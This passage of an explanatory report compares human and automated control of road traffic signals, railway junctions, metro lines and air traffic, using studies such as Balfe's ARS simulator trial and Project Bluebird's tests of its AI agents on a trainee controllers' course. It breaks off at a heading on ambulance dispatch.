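At the three junctions, the player cut the average delay by 24.4 seconds compared with SCOOT. The network that imitated the player using SCOOT's kind of data cut it by 16.5 seconds. So about two-thirds of the player's advantage seems to have come from a better strategy, and the rest from better information. By the same calculation, strategy accounted for only about a third of the advantage at the single junction. Strategy probably matters more with three junctions because each decision affects traffic at the others.

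This split is approximate. SCOOT is proprietary, and Box did not know whether it had to obey constraints, perhaps for safety, that the player could ignore. If it did, some of what looks like the player's better strategy came from having more freedom. But the player could act only every 10 seconds, while SCOOT could change the lights at any second.

The self-taught network weakens the case that human judgement is essential. With rich data, it came within 2 seconds of the player at the three junctions. Copying a person mainly made learning quicker. The network trained on the player needed 1,080 decisions, while the self-taught one needed 280,800, made over 780 simulated hours. That saving mattered more in 2014, when computing power was much more expensive. But at the single junction, the self-taught network did worse than one that had copied the player using only road sensors, so rich data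 did not guarantee a good strategy.

Informal coordination can't explain the player's success. The player controlled all three junctions alone, with no colleagues to talk to and no way to wave at a driver. The player did better than SCOOT by seeing more and choosing better, and a program could learn most of this from a record of the traffic and the player's choices. So a person's advantage over a machine is not, by itself, evidence that unrecorded adjustments between people matter.

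The game was also much easier than an officer's job. All the human results come from one player, whom Box describes as good but not exceptional compared with 846 visitors to a science exhibition who tried the single junction. The player worked for seven and a half minutes at a time, with at least half an hour's rest in between. There was no heat, noise or exhaust, and no driver ignored a red light, whereas drivers in Bangkok often entered a blocked junction against the signal. The player's figures are best read as an estimate of what a rested person with a perfect view can do.

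Box also describes an experiment in which thirty volunteers drove around a figure-of-eight test track with a signal where the two loops crossed. When a novice standing 5 metres above the road controlled the signal for 15 minutes, the average delay was 30 percent lower than with fixed timings. This supports the idea that a person with a good view can control a signal better than a timer, but it was a single short test and did not include a signal with sensors.

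### Officers at special events

Police still direct traffic by hand in many places that normally rely on automatic signals, such as around a stadium after a match. Researchers in Louisiana filmed officers at events like these and built a statistical model that estimated, second by second, the probability that an officer would give each stream of traffic the right of way. Officers tended to extend the green for the busiest direction and to avoid interrupting a steady flow. In a traffic simulation, the model sometimes did better than signals with sensors and sometimes worse, depending on the volume of traffic and how it was divided between the main and side roads.

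These officers seem to have followed a fairly regular policy, which a program can imitate. Such a program leaves out gestures, eye contact and arguments with drivers. If it reproduced an officer's results anyway, those interactions could not have mattered much to traffic flow, though they might matter for safety or for getting drivers to obey.

### Bangkok's return to manual control, and its adaptive signals

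Bangkok's police did not give up manual control after the trials, and in 2016 they ordered officers to operate signals by hand. Tang, Narupiti and Long (2025), in *Adaptive Signal Control for Reducing the Effects of Queues Spillback*, describe closely spaced junctions at Rama 4 (also spelled Rama IV) where queues still back up from one to the next and fixed-time signals cannot adjust to changing traffic. The Leeds researchers had tried to solve the same problem on this road forty years earlier. Tang and colleagues evaluated adaptive signals, which change their timings in response to traffic, as a remedy.

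In 2025, the city reported that adaptive signals had cut delays by 10 to 41 percent. Whether this counts against the officers depends on what the signals replaced. If police had been controlling the same junctions at the same times of day, the finding would reverse the 1987 result, by a wide margin at the upper end of the range. If the adaptive signals replaced fixed timings, the figures show only that they did better than a timer, as the officer at the single Bangkok junction did in 1985.

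## Do human signallers run crowded railway junctions better than automatic control?

Railway signallers set the route each train takes, so they have much more control over traffic than a police officer at a road junction. Computers have shared this work in Britain since the 1980s. In one experiment, expert signallers did better with an automatic system than without it, although they had little reason to talk to anyone during the test. In San Francisco, a switch to automatic train control disrupted service for about two weeks, but then more trains ran than before.

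### Routes, interlocking and the order of trains

Signallers keep trains apart by normally allowing only one at a time into each section of track, called a block section. To send a train through a junction, a signaller sets a route by moving the points (the rails that steer a train from one track to another) and clearing the signal that lets the driver proceed. A mechanism called the interlocking prevents the signaller from setting conflicting routes. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, note that mechanical interlockings date from the 1800s and that modern computerised ones do the same job.

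Signallers once set routes by pulling levers connected to the trackside equipment. They began using panels of buttons in the 1950s and computer screens in the 1980s. The work became less physical, but the signaller still had to choose which train went first.

Suppose a late express and a punctual local train reach a junction together and will share one track beyond it. If the local goes first, the express loses another 5 minutes behind it. If the express goes first, the local waits 2 minutes. Sending the express first seems better, unless the local then misses its turn at the next junction and waits another 6 minutes there. Interlocking doesn't help with this choice because both orders are safe. A poor choice normally causes delays rather than deaths, so railways can try different ways of choosing without much danger.

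### Automatic Route Setting

Signalling centres in Britain have used Automatic Route Setting, or ARS, since the late 1980s. It sets routes from the timetable as trains arrive and resolves conflicts between them by comparing their positions and delays. Modern Railways' *Meanwhile, should we rename ARS?* describes a dispute in 2013 over whether ARS could do much more than follow the timetable. Engineers who had helped to develop it insisted that it could. The inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail collision heard that its ingenuity could cause difficulties for drivers at Paddington by sending them through the station approach on an unexpected route.

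ARS is weakest when trains are running off the timetable. Balfe and colleagues explain that its algorithms can't account for every circumstance, or for timetable changes made since they were designed, so signallers can't rely on it during disruption. Balfe also interviewed signallers at their workstations for a doctoral thesis, *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (2010), and found that the planning data was sometimes poor, ARS gave little feedback about what it was doing, and signallers had few ways to direct it.

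Signallers still found a way to override ARS. On their screens, they can place a "reminder" on a signal, which prevents anyone from setting a route to or from it. Reminders are mainly for safety, such as protecting a closed section of track, but signallers also use them to stop ARS from setting a route they disagree with.

Modern Railways acknowledges that automatic route setting does not always do what signallers would have done, but argues that it should make better decisions than a person under pressure. An override shows only that the signaller disagreed with the system. Finding out whether the signaller was right would require working out how the trains would have run without the override.

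Sometimes a person has to decide because the software is restricted. Around 2018, signallers still set routes by hand on the central section of Thameslink, a railway through London with a peak service of 24 trains an hour, or one every two and a half minutes. New planning software was due to send revised timetables to a simple route-setting program, but it could not change anything scheduled within the next five minutes.

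Northbound trains reach Blackfriars Junction three minutes after leaving Elephant & Castle, or four minutes after leaving London Bridge. If a train stood too long at Elephant & Castle, the planning software could detect the problem but could not let the London Bridge train go first. A signaller would have to notice the long stop and change the order by hand, which requires only permission to act quickly, not conversation or private knowledge. A rival product at Swindon avoided the restriction by passing its revised plans to an enhanced version of Automatic Route Setting, which could resolve small inconsistencies.

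### Six signallers in a simulator

Balfe and colleagues tested three levels of automation with six signallers from a large London signal box. All six had worked there for at least five years, and the simulator reproduced an area and timetable they handled every day. At the low level, the signallers set every route themselves. At the medium level, they could set up auto-routes, fixed paths that every arriving train follows until the signaller cancels them. At the high level, they worked with Automatic Route Setting (ARS).

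Each signaller completed a 30-minute run at every level, in an order that varied between signallers. Halfway through each run, a researcher announced the closure of a platform at a busy station, and the signaller had to route trains around it. The simulator scored the whole run by comparing the trains' performance with the timetable. The signallers rated their workload on a nine-point scale every two minutes.

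| Level of automation | Mean score | Mean workload before closure | Mean workload after closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: manual route setting | 75.2% | 4.40 | 5.52 |
| Medium: auto-routes | 81.8% | 3.31 | 4.37 |
| High: ARS | 84.8% | 1.77 | 3.69 |

Automation clearly helped, and the six scores varied much less with ARS than at the other levels. But two signallers did better with auto-routes than with ARS, and the average difference between these levels was small enough to be due to chance.

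Auto-routes do not choose between trains, yet they produced about 70 percent of the improvement from manual control to ARS. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from sparing signallers the work of setting each route. Balfe and colleagues also suggest that manual control may have scored worse because setting routes took time, rather than because signallers made poorer decisions.

The signallers supervised ARS during the experiment, and after the platform closure they used reminders to force it to make the right decisions. They spent about five to seven times as long placing reminders with ARS as at the other two levels, although the closed platform needed protection at every level. The score of 84.8 percent therefore measures how the signallers and ARS performed together, and we don't know how ARS would have done unsupervised.

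When the platform closed, workload rose by 1.9 points under ARS and by about 1.1 points at the other levels. Before the closure, signallers using ARS had often sat back and watched. Afterwards, they had to route trains around the platform by hand and probably work out what was happening elsewhere. Balfe and colleagues compare this to "clumsy automation", which reduces work when there is already little of it but becomes a burden when there is a lot. The comparison only partly fits ARS, which kept setting routes in the unaffected area. Even after the closure, signallers using ARS reported less work than signallers setting routes manually had reported before it.

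These results are weaker evidence about disruption than about the run as a whole. The simulator gave no separate score for the second half, so ARS might have gained its entire advantage before the platform closed. The disruption also lasted only 15 minutes, whereas a real one can become more complicated over several hours.

The researchers deliberately limited communication because they worried that the extra work would hide the effects of automation. Many railway disruptions involve a lot of communication, which is partly why they chose a platform closure, and an expert in the next room handled any necessary messages. On a real day, a signaller might learn from a colleague that a train was about to leave late, information ARS would not have. But phone calls also take up time, and ARS can keep setting routes while the signaller talks. Realistic communication could therefore have helped either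 the human signallers or ARS.

### Overhearing and talking aloud on the London Underground

In *Collaboration and control*, Heath and Luff (1992) studied informal communication of this kind in London Underground control rooms. They were concerned that new technologies might fail because they did not suit ordinary ways of working. According to AcaWiki's account of their companion study, the controller in the Bakerloo line control room managed the gaps between trains, while the information assistant dealt with station managers and made announcements. A University of St Andrews description says the two sat side by side, each with their own screens, facing a large diagram with lights that showed the trains' progress. When the controller changed a train's journey, the assistant would announce the change to passengers, often after hardly any conversation.

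Staff coordinated partly by making their own work easy to notice. *Technology and social interaction* (Heath, Knoblauch and Luff, 2000) describes how controllers revising the timetable during disruption, a task known as "reformation", talked through the changes aloud so that colleagues could follow them. When they called a driver by radio, they pronounced particular words or sentences so that others in the room could overhear. A suspect package at a station might force staff to evacuate passengers, empty trains, cut off part of the line and reschedule crews, with no time to brief one another about every step.

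Staff also drew attention to problems without openly interrupting. In one incident, a controller was on the phone and had not reacted to a crisis on the railway line, so the assistant tried to get the controller's attention by glancing rapidly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor.

This is strong evidence that staff coordinated informally under time pressure, but the studies did not measure how late trains would have run without that coordination. Some of the talk probably made up for the paper timetable, on which colleagues could easily miss a controller's changes. Heath and Luff proposed an electronic timetable that would distribute changes immediately, and suggested that an algorithm might later predict their effects. They also warned against giving everyone a separate display, because staff would find it harder to notice what a colleague was looking at.

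Staff may still need this coordination when trains run automatically. In *The collaborative production of computer commands in command and control*, Luff and Heath (2000) recorded staff using a system that automatically controlled trains on an urban railway. Controllers coordinated the commands they typed with what their colleagues were doing, and the colleagues adjusted their own work in turn. The staff still had to agree, often tacitly, on which commands to enter.

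### San Francisco's Muni Metro

San Francisco's Muni Metro is a light rail system with several street lines that merge into a shared tunnel under Market Street. *Communications-Based Train Control (CBTC) Before/After Cost Effectiveness Study* (Rojas and Phillips, 2011), written for the US Federal Transit Administration, examined the system's change to automatic control.

The old signals were supposed to let 40 trains an hour through the tunnel, but in practice allowed 23 to 26. To carry enough passengers, staff coupled trains from different lines at the tunnel entrances and separated them on the way out. A delay on one street could therefore hold up a train from another line. Under the new system, a central computer tracked each train and controlled its speed, brakes, doors and route through the tunnel, while an operator stayed in the cab. Preliminary studies had predicted a capacity of 60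 trains an hour.

The full switch to automatic control came on Saturday 22 August 1998. Some trains could not connect to the computer at the tunnel entrance, and others lost the connection inside. Each time, the operator had to radio a control room with one dispatcher and one voice channel. Trains queued several deep at the entrances, some doors failed to open, and some trains took the wrong branch. Operators could not warn passengers about a wrong turn because their displays showed little except that the train was in automatic mode. In a few cases, stranded passengers opened the emergency doors and walked out along the tunnel.

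On 3 September, Muni removed 20 older cars that lacked the new equipment. By the following week, more trains were getting through the tunnel than had under the old signals, and the number kept rising for several months.

| Measure | Old signals | Automatic control |
|---|---|---|
| Peak trains per hour through the tunnel | 23–26 | 33–37 |
| Peak cars per hour through the tunnel | About 70 | About 50 |
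| Time lost to coupling, per trip into or out of the tunnel | About 2 min | None |
| Train-control incidents per day | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Trackside maintenance, hours per mile per year | 950 | 350 |

The rise in the number of trains overstates the improvement, because the new trains had one or two cars and the old ones had three or four. The number of cars per hour fell by about 30 percent. Ridership stayed roughly stable, but Rojas and Phillips infer from this that Muni used the space in its cars more efficiently. Muni no longer had to couple cars from different lines, so it could schedule each line to suit demand.

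In Rojas and Phillips's model, passengers waited slightly longer on average but avoided spending about 365,000 hours a year on trains that were coupling or uncoupling. The automatic system cost $104 million, compared with an estimated $116 million for overhauling the old signals. Rojas and Phillips concluded that it provided a net benefit over its 30-year life. They did not put a price on the extra incidents because the logs had too little detail about how serious these were.

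It is hard to tell how much of the collapse automation itself caused. Communication between trains and the computer was clearly unreliable. During the first few months, about 3 to 5 percent of trains had trouble joining the system and 4 to 6 percent lost contact in the tunnel. But Muni was also replacing its entire fleet and had to run a mixture of old and new cars. *Muni Metro Meltdown Analysis* (Mlynarik, 1998), written for a riders' group that was fiercely critical of the project, reports that Muni had consistently put fewer than 65 cars into service even before the switch, although its timetable called for more than 90. If so, the shortage of cars was partly an older problem.

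At the same time, Muni had also extended the N line to another railway station, brought in a new way of checking fares, and stopped passengers from boarding trains in the wrong direction to get a seat before the train turned round. Mlynarik blamed managers for making several projects depend on one another with no fallback if one failed.

The same control technology had run Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain since 1985, but under easier conditions. SkyTrain was a new railway, completely separate from road traffic, and it ran for 15 months before the provincial government approved it. In San Francisco, trains arrived from busy streets, and engineers planned to test the new system at night while the old signals controlled trains by day.

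The loss of informal coordination explains little of this collapse. The staff who coupled trains did a visible job that the new system no longer needed, and the service recovered without them. Poor information did make the collapse worse, since the remaining operators could not see where the computer was sending them and one dispatcher could not answer everyone. A better radio link between trains and dispatchers would have helped, but the disruption began with faults in the machinery.

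The manual fallback was still weak years later. SFMTA's *Here's What Happened with This Morning's Commute*, an apology from the city's transport agency, describes a failure of the central computer. Restarting it took about five minutes, but restoring contact with roughly 40 trains took more than an hour because they could reconnect only at specific locations. Until they reconnected, the trains had to run at less than half their automatic speed.

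San Francisco has nevertheless chosen more automatic control. SFMTA's *Train Control Upgrade Project* describes plans to replace the ageing system and extend train control to the street lines. The agency expects the replacement to improve efficiency in the tunnels by about 20 percent, according to SFMTA's *Shorter, Smoother Rides on Muni Metro*.

### Automatic trains on busy metros

Metros provide the best evidence that automation can cope with dense traffic. Modern Railways reports a 2018 conference talk in which Ivan Curties, an engineer at Transport for London, said that an Underground line with signals designed for 33 trains an hour runs all 33. Trains can run this close together because automatic operation drives and brakes them consistently. Muni's tunnel could eventually sustain 45 to 48 trains an hour, although its trains were much shorter.

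An Underground line is also simpler than a main-line junction. It has few junctions, one company runs all the trains, and every train stops at every station, so most of the coordination between trains can follow explicit rules. The success of automatic operation on these lines is evidence against the idea that dense traffic alone makes automation fail, but it is weaker evidence about dense traffic that also depends on informal bargaining.

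The Underground had more trouble automating the decisions that keep trains evenly spaced. Its regulation software makes many small adjustments at once, and Curties said people find it almost impossible to understand what it is doing. On the Jubilee line, staff disliked seeing trains held for no apparent reason. A second attempt, on the Central line, ran into problems with testing the algorithms and getting staff to accept them. The software then worked on the Victoria line. Staff evidently don't always need to understand each decision for automation to succeed, though not understanding can make them resist it.

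A railway can return to manual driving for reasons other than people driving better. Washington's Metro normally ran its trains automatically until a fatal crash in 2009. Federal investigators found that a faulty track circuit in the control system was responsible, according to WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). The circuit failed to detect a train, a fault unrelated to informal coordination. Metro has since been bringing automatic operation back, and early results on two lines were good.

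### AI advice for German dispatchers

Germany is trying computer advice on its main lines, where traffic is more varied than on a metro. Richta describes an assistant that combines AI methods with mathematical optimisation in *Automatische Dispositions-Assistenz auf Basis des Produktionsmodells Betrieb (ADA-PMB)*. It recommends a plan for all the trains in an area, and human dispatchers decide what to do with it. The assistant is meant to improve punctuality and ease the effects of a dispatcher shortage.

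The assistant should also treat trains without discrimination and avoid creating new conflicts further along. Meeting these goals could give it an advantage over informal coordination. A dispatcher may delay a competitor by doing a favour for a familiar train company, or clear one junction without seeing the queue forming at the next.

Germany's Taskforce zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a group set up to make the railway more reliable, recommended 22 measures that could take effect quickly, some of them on dispatching. A draft by the taskforce includes ready-made plans for disruptions and binding agreements between train companies on how to settle conflicts. Both would replace some improvisation with written rules, which a computer could later follow. The draft would also add human attention by assigning staff to look after trains from start to destination.

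## Why do people still make the decisions in air traffic control?

A railway can let a computer choose which train goes first because the interlocking blocks any dangerous route. Air traffic control has no equivalent safeguard. The same instructions set the order of aircraft and keep them apart, and an airliner in flight can't stop and wait as a train can. Computers gather flight data, predict paths and warn of conflicts, but people still decide what to tell pilots.

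In a recent British test, two computer programs kept simulated aircraft apart but fell short of the safety standard that instructors set for trainees. The test left out nearly all the talking controllers do, so the loss of informal coordination can't explain why the programs fell short.

### Sectors, clearances and separation

Controllers divide the sky into blocks called sectors. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the 32 basic sectors of the London Area Control Centre, which manages high-level traffic. Staff combine sectors to balance the workload, so between 5 and 15 groups are usually active. Each group normally has one tactical controller, often supported by a planning controller.

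The tactical controller gives pilots clearances, such as instructions to turn, climb to a certain level or fly straight to a certain point. Each aircraft that will cross into another sector has an agreed place and height of arrival. Standing rules set many of these, and the two sectors' controllers negotiate others as needed. At the handover, the pilot switches to the next controller's radio frequency.

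Separation is the minimum distance between aircraft. British trainees on the basic course learn to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) apart vertically. They also learn to ensure separation, which means giving clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if nobody gave another instruction.

Suppose two airliners 50 nautical miles apart are flying towards each other, each at 8 miles a minute. One is level at 33,000 feet. The other is at 30,000 feet, and its pilot wants to climb to 36,000. They will be within 5 miles of each other in about 2.8 minutes. If the lower aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will be safely above the other after 2 minutes. If it manages only 1,000 feet a minute, perhaps because it is heavy, it will be just 200 feet below the other when they come within 5 miles. A careful controller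 would clear it to 32,000 feet and allow the rest of the climb once the two have passed. The direct climb would probably have worked, but stopping at 32,000 feet is safe even if the climb is slow or the radio fails.

Coordination in air traffic control is dense, but much of it is formal. Controllers and pilots use standard phrases, and written procedures cover most handovers. If informality makes coordination hard to automate, air traffic control should be easier to automate than you would expect from its speed.

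### Two programs take a trainee controllers' course

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project tested two AI agents on exercises from NATS's five-month basic course for new trainees. The agents are programs that choose and issue clearances themselves.

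Hawk followed rules that its designers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon was an optimiser that represented each aircraft's route as a series of points and heights, and repeatedly adjusted them to search for a safe and efficient set of routes. Neither agent was a large language model.

Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises that the project had kept hidden from it. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report grading the agent on four areas of competence. A certified assessor then considered the three reports together and judged each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There was no fixed pass mark. The assessor could excuse a small, isolated error but not a pattern of errors.

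| Agent and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Revised Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A trainee has to be satisfactory in every area, so both agents failed. Neither agent allowed a loss of separation, but the assessor faulted Falcon for not ensuring safety in several situations, and Hawk for giving one unsafe clearance and failing six times to ensure separation. A program that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect safety score.

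Hawk's progress between January and August suggests that designers can turn some expert judgement into rules. In January, three aircraft under its control failed to reach the height agreed with the next sector, and the assessor thought its planning took too little account of the bigger picture. The designers changed its rules so that it detected conflicts and positioned aircraft earlier. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed height.

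Falcon's marks are harder to interpret. It tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable techniques that instructors teach, so it may have lost some marks for not controlling traffic as a person would. Controlling like a person is still useful while people work alongside the machine, because a controller who takes over a sector needs to understand the plan already under way. It would matter less if machines also ran the neighbouring sectors.

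The grades also depend on the judgement of a few people. To check how consistent instructors are, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven of them independently grade each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their scores was 0.59, which is moderate agreement (1 would be perfect). The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. The published results do not include trainees' grades on the three final exercises, so the agents' grades there can be compared with the required standard but not with human performance.

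The test omitted much of a controller's job. The agents sent clearances through software, so nobody assessed their radio communication. The project also left out human factors, such as resilience after a mistake. It set the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so Falcon and the revised Hawk passed "coordination" mostly by delivering aircraft as agreed. The test did not cover resolving a conflict by negotiating with the next sector.

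The agents failed on safety even though these omissions made the test easier. Their designers had not yet turned the instructors' idea of safety into something a program could follow. This problem comes from unstated goals rather than missing conversation, and Hawk's improvement in other areas is some reason to think more work would reduce it.

### From the simulator to live traffic

Processing power was another limit. In an account published by CANSO, the trade association for air traffic control providers, the Bluebird team attributed one agent's trouble to slow computing rather than to its method. The team planned to improve the code so the agent would run more smoothly in real time, then test it again. If the team is right, part of the failure has little to do with the nature of the work.

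The project's next milestone was a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live traffic data but no aircraft follows its instructions. Researchers can then compare its decisions with the controllers' (Silicon UK, *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*). Aerospace America, the magazine of a US engineering society, reported that the project planned the trial for 2026. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) still described the trial as an aim and said that the ability to handle live data was under development. Bluebird does not appear to have published any results from a shadow trial.

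Even a successful shadow trial would be a better test of the agent's single decisions than of half an hour of control, because the live traffic follows the controller's choices. If the agent would turn an aircraft left and the controller turns it right, only a simulation can show what would have happened after a left turn.

Newer agents may do better than Hawk and Falcon. The case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes one that Bluebird trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The simulator can run up to 200 times faster than real time, which makes the many thousands of hours of practice feasible. It also varies how aircraft climb and how quickly pilots respond, so an agent can't simply memorise perfect trajectories.

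Keane and colleagues describe the agents as able to select and carry out actions themselves, subject to some human override. But NATS's *Project Bluebird* gives a more modest purpose, which is that agents may one day "help and potentially advise" controllers.

### The work that paper strips did

The strongest evidence of informal coordination in air traffic control comes from studies of paper flight strips. For decades, controllers had a strip for each flight, printed with details such as its call sign, route and expected height, and kept the strips in a rack beside the radar screen. They wrote each new clearance on the flight's strip, so it recorded what the aircraft had been told to do.

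*Faltering from Ethnography to Design* (Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, 1992) draws on long observation of controllers in London. Controllers put flight strips in order by hand, and pushed one partly out of the rack to mark a possible problem. Anyone standing nearby could see from the rack how busy the sector was and which aircraft needed attention. Sorting the strips also made the controller consider each flight and how it fitted with the others. A computer that took over this apparent chore might therefore leave the controller knowing less about the traffic, even if it sorted the strips perfectly.

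*Is Paper Safer?* (Mackay, 1999) is based on four months spent with a team of controllers near Paris and a comparison of eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands. Two controllers could work on the same set of paper flight strips, and one could alert the other by moving a strip or handing it over, without interrupting a radio call. Several attempts to replace paper had failed because controllers would not give it up. Mackay did not blame stubbornness, and proposed adding computer functions to the paper strips instead of removing the strips.

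Both studies are good evidence of what the strips did, but they do not show that controllers would perform worse without them. *Controlling Traffic Without Flight Progress Strips* (Albright, Truitt and colleagues, 1994) tested this by having experienced American controllers manage simulated traffic with and without strips. Without them, controllers looked at the radar more and requested flight plans from the computer more often, but performed about as well overall. However, the sessions were short, and a simulation of this kind can't show how a team would cope with a difficult shift.

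A longer test began in Britain in 2011, when NATS replaced the paper strips in its London en route control room with a system called iFACTS. Controllers now enter clearances on a screen, and the system predicts where aircraft will go and warns of conflicts. Controllers continued to handle heavy traffic, so the paper itself cannot have been indispensable. A screen can still display a shared list and let a controller mark a flight for attention, but a nudge or a strip placed in a colleague's hand is harder to reproduce.

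Replacing paper strips with electronic records has also turned part of an informal practice into data that a machine can learn from. Bluebird's simulator draws on data from more than 20 million flights, which includes the clearances that controllers entered but not the glances that prompted them.

British trainees still learn with paper strips. Bluebird's simulator updates an electronic board automatically, but Bluebird did not assess how agents used it. In an April 2026 post quoted by Travel Tomorrow, the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, announced that control towers were replacing paper strips because "PAPER HANDOFFS just don't cut it anymore".

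### Storms, emergencies and failed computers

Informal coordination probably matters more when flights can't follow the plan. When a line of thunderstorms crosses a busy route, pilots ask to fly around it, often on different sides and at short notice. Each detour may take an aircraft into a sector whose controllers were not expecting it, so controllers have to renegotiate agreements they would normally take for granted. The Bluebird test fixed those agreements beforehand, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would handle changes to them.

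Some emergencies mostly follow a set procedure. A pilot whose radio fails sets a special code that appears on the controller's screen, then follows published rules that a program could also apply. Others need more improvisation, such as when a sick passenger, a fuel shortage and a closed runway coincide. Pepper and colleagues say a full safety evaluation must include radio failures and intrusions into controlled airspace, but they leave these mostly to future work. Such events are also rare in the records an agent would learn from.

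People are not always a good fallback, as a failure in Britain showed on 28 August 2023. An airline submitted a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that passed over two navigation points with the same code, one in North Dakota and the other in northern France. NATS's flight-plan software wrongly identified the North Dakota point as the one after British airspace. It could not process the resulting route and shut down to avoid passing on data that might be wrong. The backup system received the same plan and also shut down within seconds.

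Controllers could still see aircraft and talk to pilots, and the centre had about four hours of processed flight data. Once that ran out, staff would have to enter plans by hand at about 60 an hour, a small fraction of the automatic rate. NATS therefore restricted the number of flights until engineers fixed the fault. The independent review for Britain's aviation regulator found that the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers.

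A person might have recognised the software's mistake at once, since an aircraft that has just crossed Britain on its way to Paris would not fly to North Dakota next. But no team of people could have matched the software's speed. Controllers' skill kept the aircraft already in the air safe, but the number of flights the system could handle depended on software processing information automatically.

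A failure in the equipment that controllers rely on also halted departures across the United States for about five hours on 13 November 2026. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) traced the halt to a network update that caused a crash. *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reports that officials blamed a router that failed during routine maintenance. If a computer made the controllers' decisions, aircraft would depend more on networks like these, unless engineers also gave the computer a fallback that worked without them.

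### Relying on an imperfect warning

Most help for controllers today is decision support. Carvell and colleagues say existing tools predict flight paths and identify possible conflicts, but do not suggest what to do about them. Even a warning can change how well a person does the job.

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports two experiments in which experienced controllers handled simulated traffic with and without a tool that warned of conflicts. The simulation represented free flight, a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own routes, making conflicts harder for controllers to anticipate. When the tool was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In the second experiment, the tool failed to warn of a conflict, and controllers were more likely to detect it when they were working without the tool.

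The tool made people worse at the cases it missed, but this does not show that they did worse overall. Suppose that controllers working alone detect 95 percent of conflicts in time, but that when they use a tool, they detect only half of the conflicts it misses. A tool that detects 99 percent would raise the total to 99.5 percent, while one that detects 80 percent would lower it to 90 percent. With these invented figures, a tool lowers the total if it misses more than 10 percent of conflicts.

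By the same sum, a modest improvement in a machine can matter a great deal. Its average accuracy isn't enough to judge it by, because the conflicts it misses may be the most dangerous ones. The sum also leaves out false alarms, which can lead controllers to disregard the tool. Supervising a machine is difficult in other fields too.

### The case for more automation

Staffing is one of the better arguments for giving machines more of the work. Controllers take about three years to train, and Silicon UK mentions a shortage that systems like Bluebird's could ease. A machine should therefore sometimes be compared with a tired controller handling two sectors, or with a delayed flight, rather than with a rested expert. NATS already uses Bluebird's simulator to assess job applicants.

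People also make mistakes, and aviation has long relied on a machine to catch the worst of them. Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system (TCAS) that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. Pilots must follow these instructions even if a controller tells them to do something else, and on some Airbus models the autopilot can carry out the manoeuvre. This dense coordination happens within seconds and without conversation. It works because the problem is narrow and both machines follow the same rules.

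Mixing human and automated control is dangerous. In 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen, in southern Germany, while one controller in Zurich was covering two workstations. The controller noticed late and told a Russian airliner to descend. The airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo jet, followed their own TCAS instruction and also descended. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew, so the collision resulted from a lack of common ground as well as poor staffing. Aviation authorities responded by making the rule to obey TCAS more explicit instead of returning the decision to people.

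The newest American project, SMART, supports earlier planning rather than such last-minute decisions. It began limited operation around Washington on 21 September 2026. The system combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. Staff can then consider changes to routes and schedules hours or days ahead (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*).

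The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the system a "planning layer" and says that controllers remain responsible for separation. The agency complains that airlines and controllers now plan from different data, so conflicts may emerge only when an aircraft is at the gate or already in the air. A shared forecast could help settle some of these conflicts while there is still slack. That would reduce the need for quick adjustments later without requiring a machine to make them.

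People also review SMART's advice at several points. Specialists in Washington send recommendations to a national command centre, which forwards them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to act on them (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). Secretary Duffy answered "hell no" when asked whether AI would replace controllers and manage the airspace, Travel Tomorrow reports.

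The early results are encouraging but small. Ryan reports that by 10 November the FAA had credited SMART with helping to find new routes for 180 flights, which on average took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, and 30 hours of flying saved in total. The agency did not say how it estimated what would have happened without the tool, or whether other flights lost time as a result.

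The FAA nevertheless announced it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route centres. More than two dozen members of Congress had asked it in October to suspend the first phase until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation. If that evaluation began at the launch, the agency decided to expand SMART only 50 days into it. Problems with SMART over the next few months would not necessarily count against the idea behind it, because a rushed introduction is one of the rival explanations for automation's failures.

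Alaska Airlines' experience offers some support for that idea, though on a smaller scale. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the airline's dispatchers, who plan and follow its flights, at first distrusted similar technology. Bret Peyton of the airline said it took time to persuade them that the tool was a decision-making aid that would not "run rogue". Sceptics doubt that it will scale to all US airspace. An airline can choose which of its own flights to delay, but a national system has to divide delays between competitors, and a better forecast does not determine how to divide them.

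## What happened when ambulance dispatch was automated?

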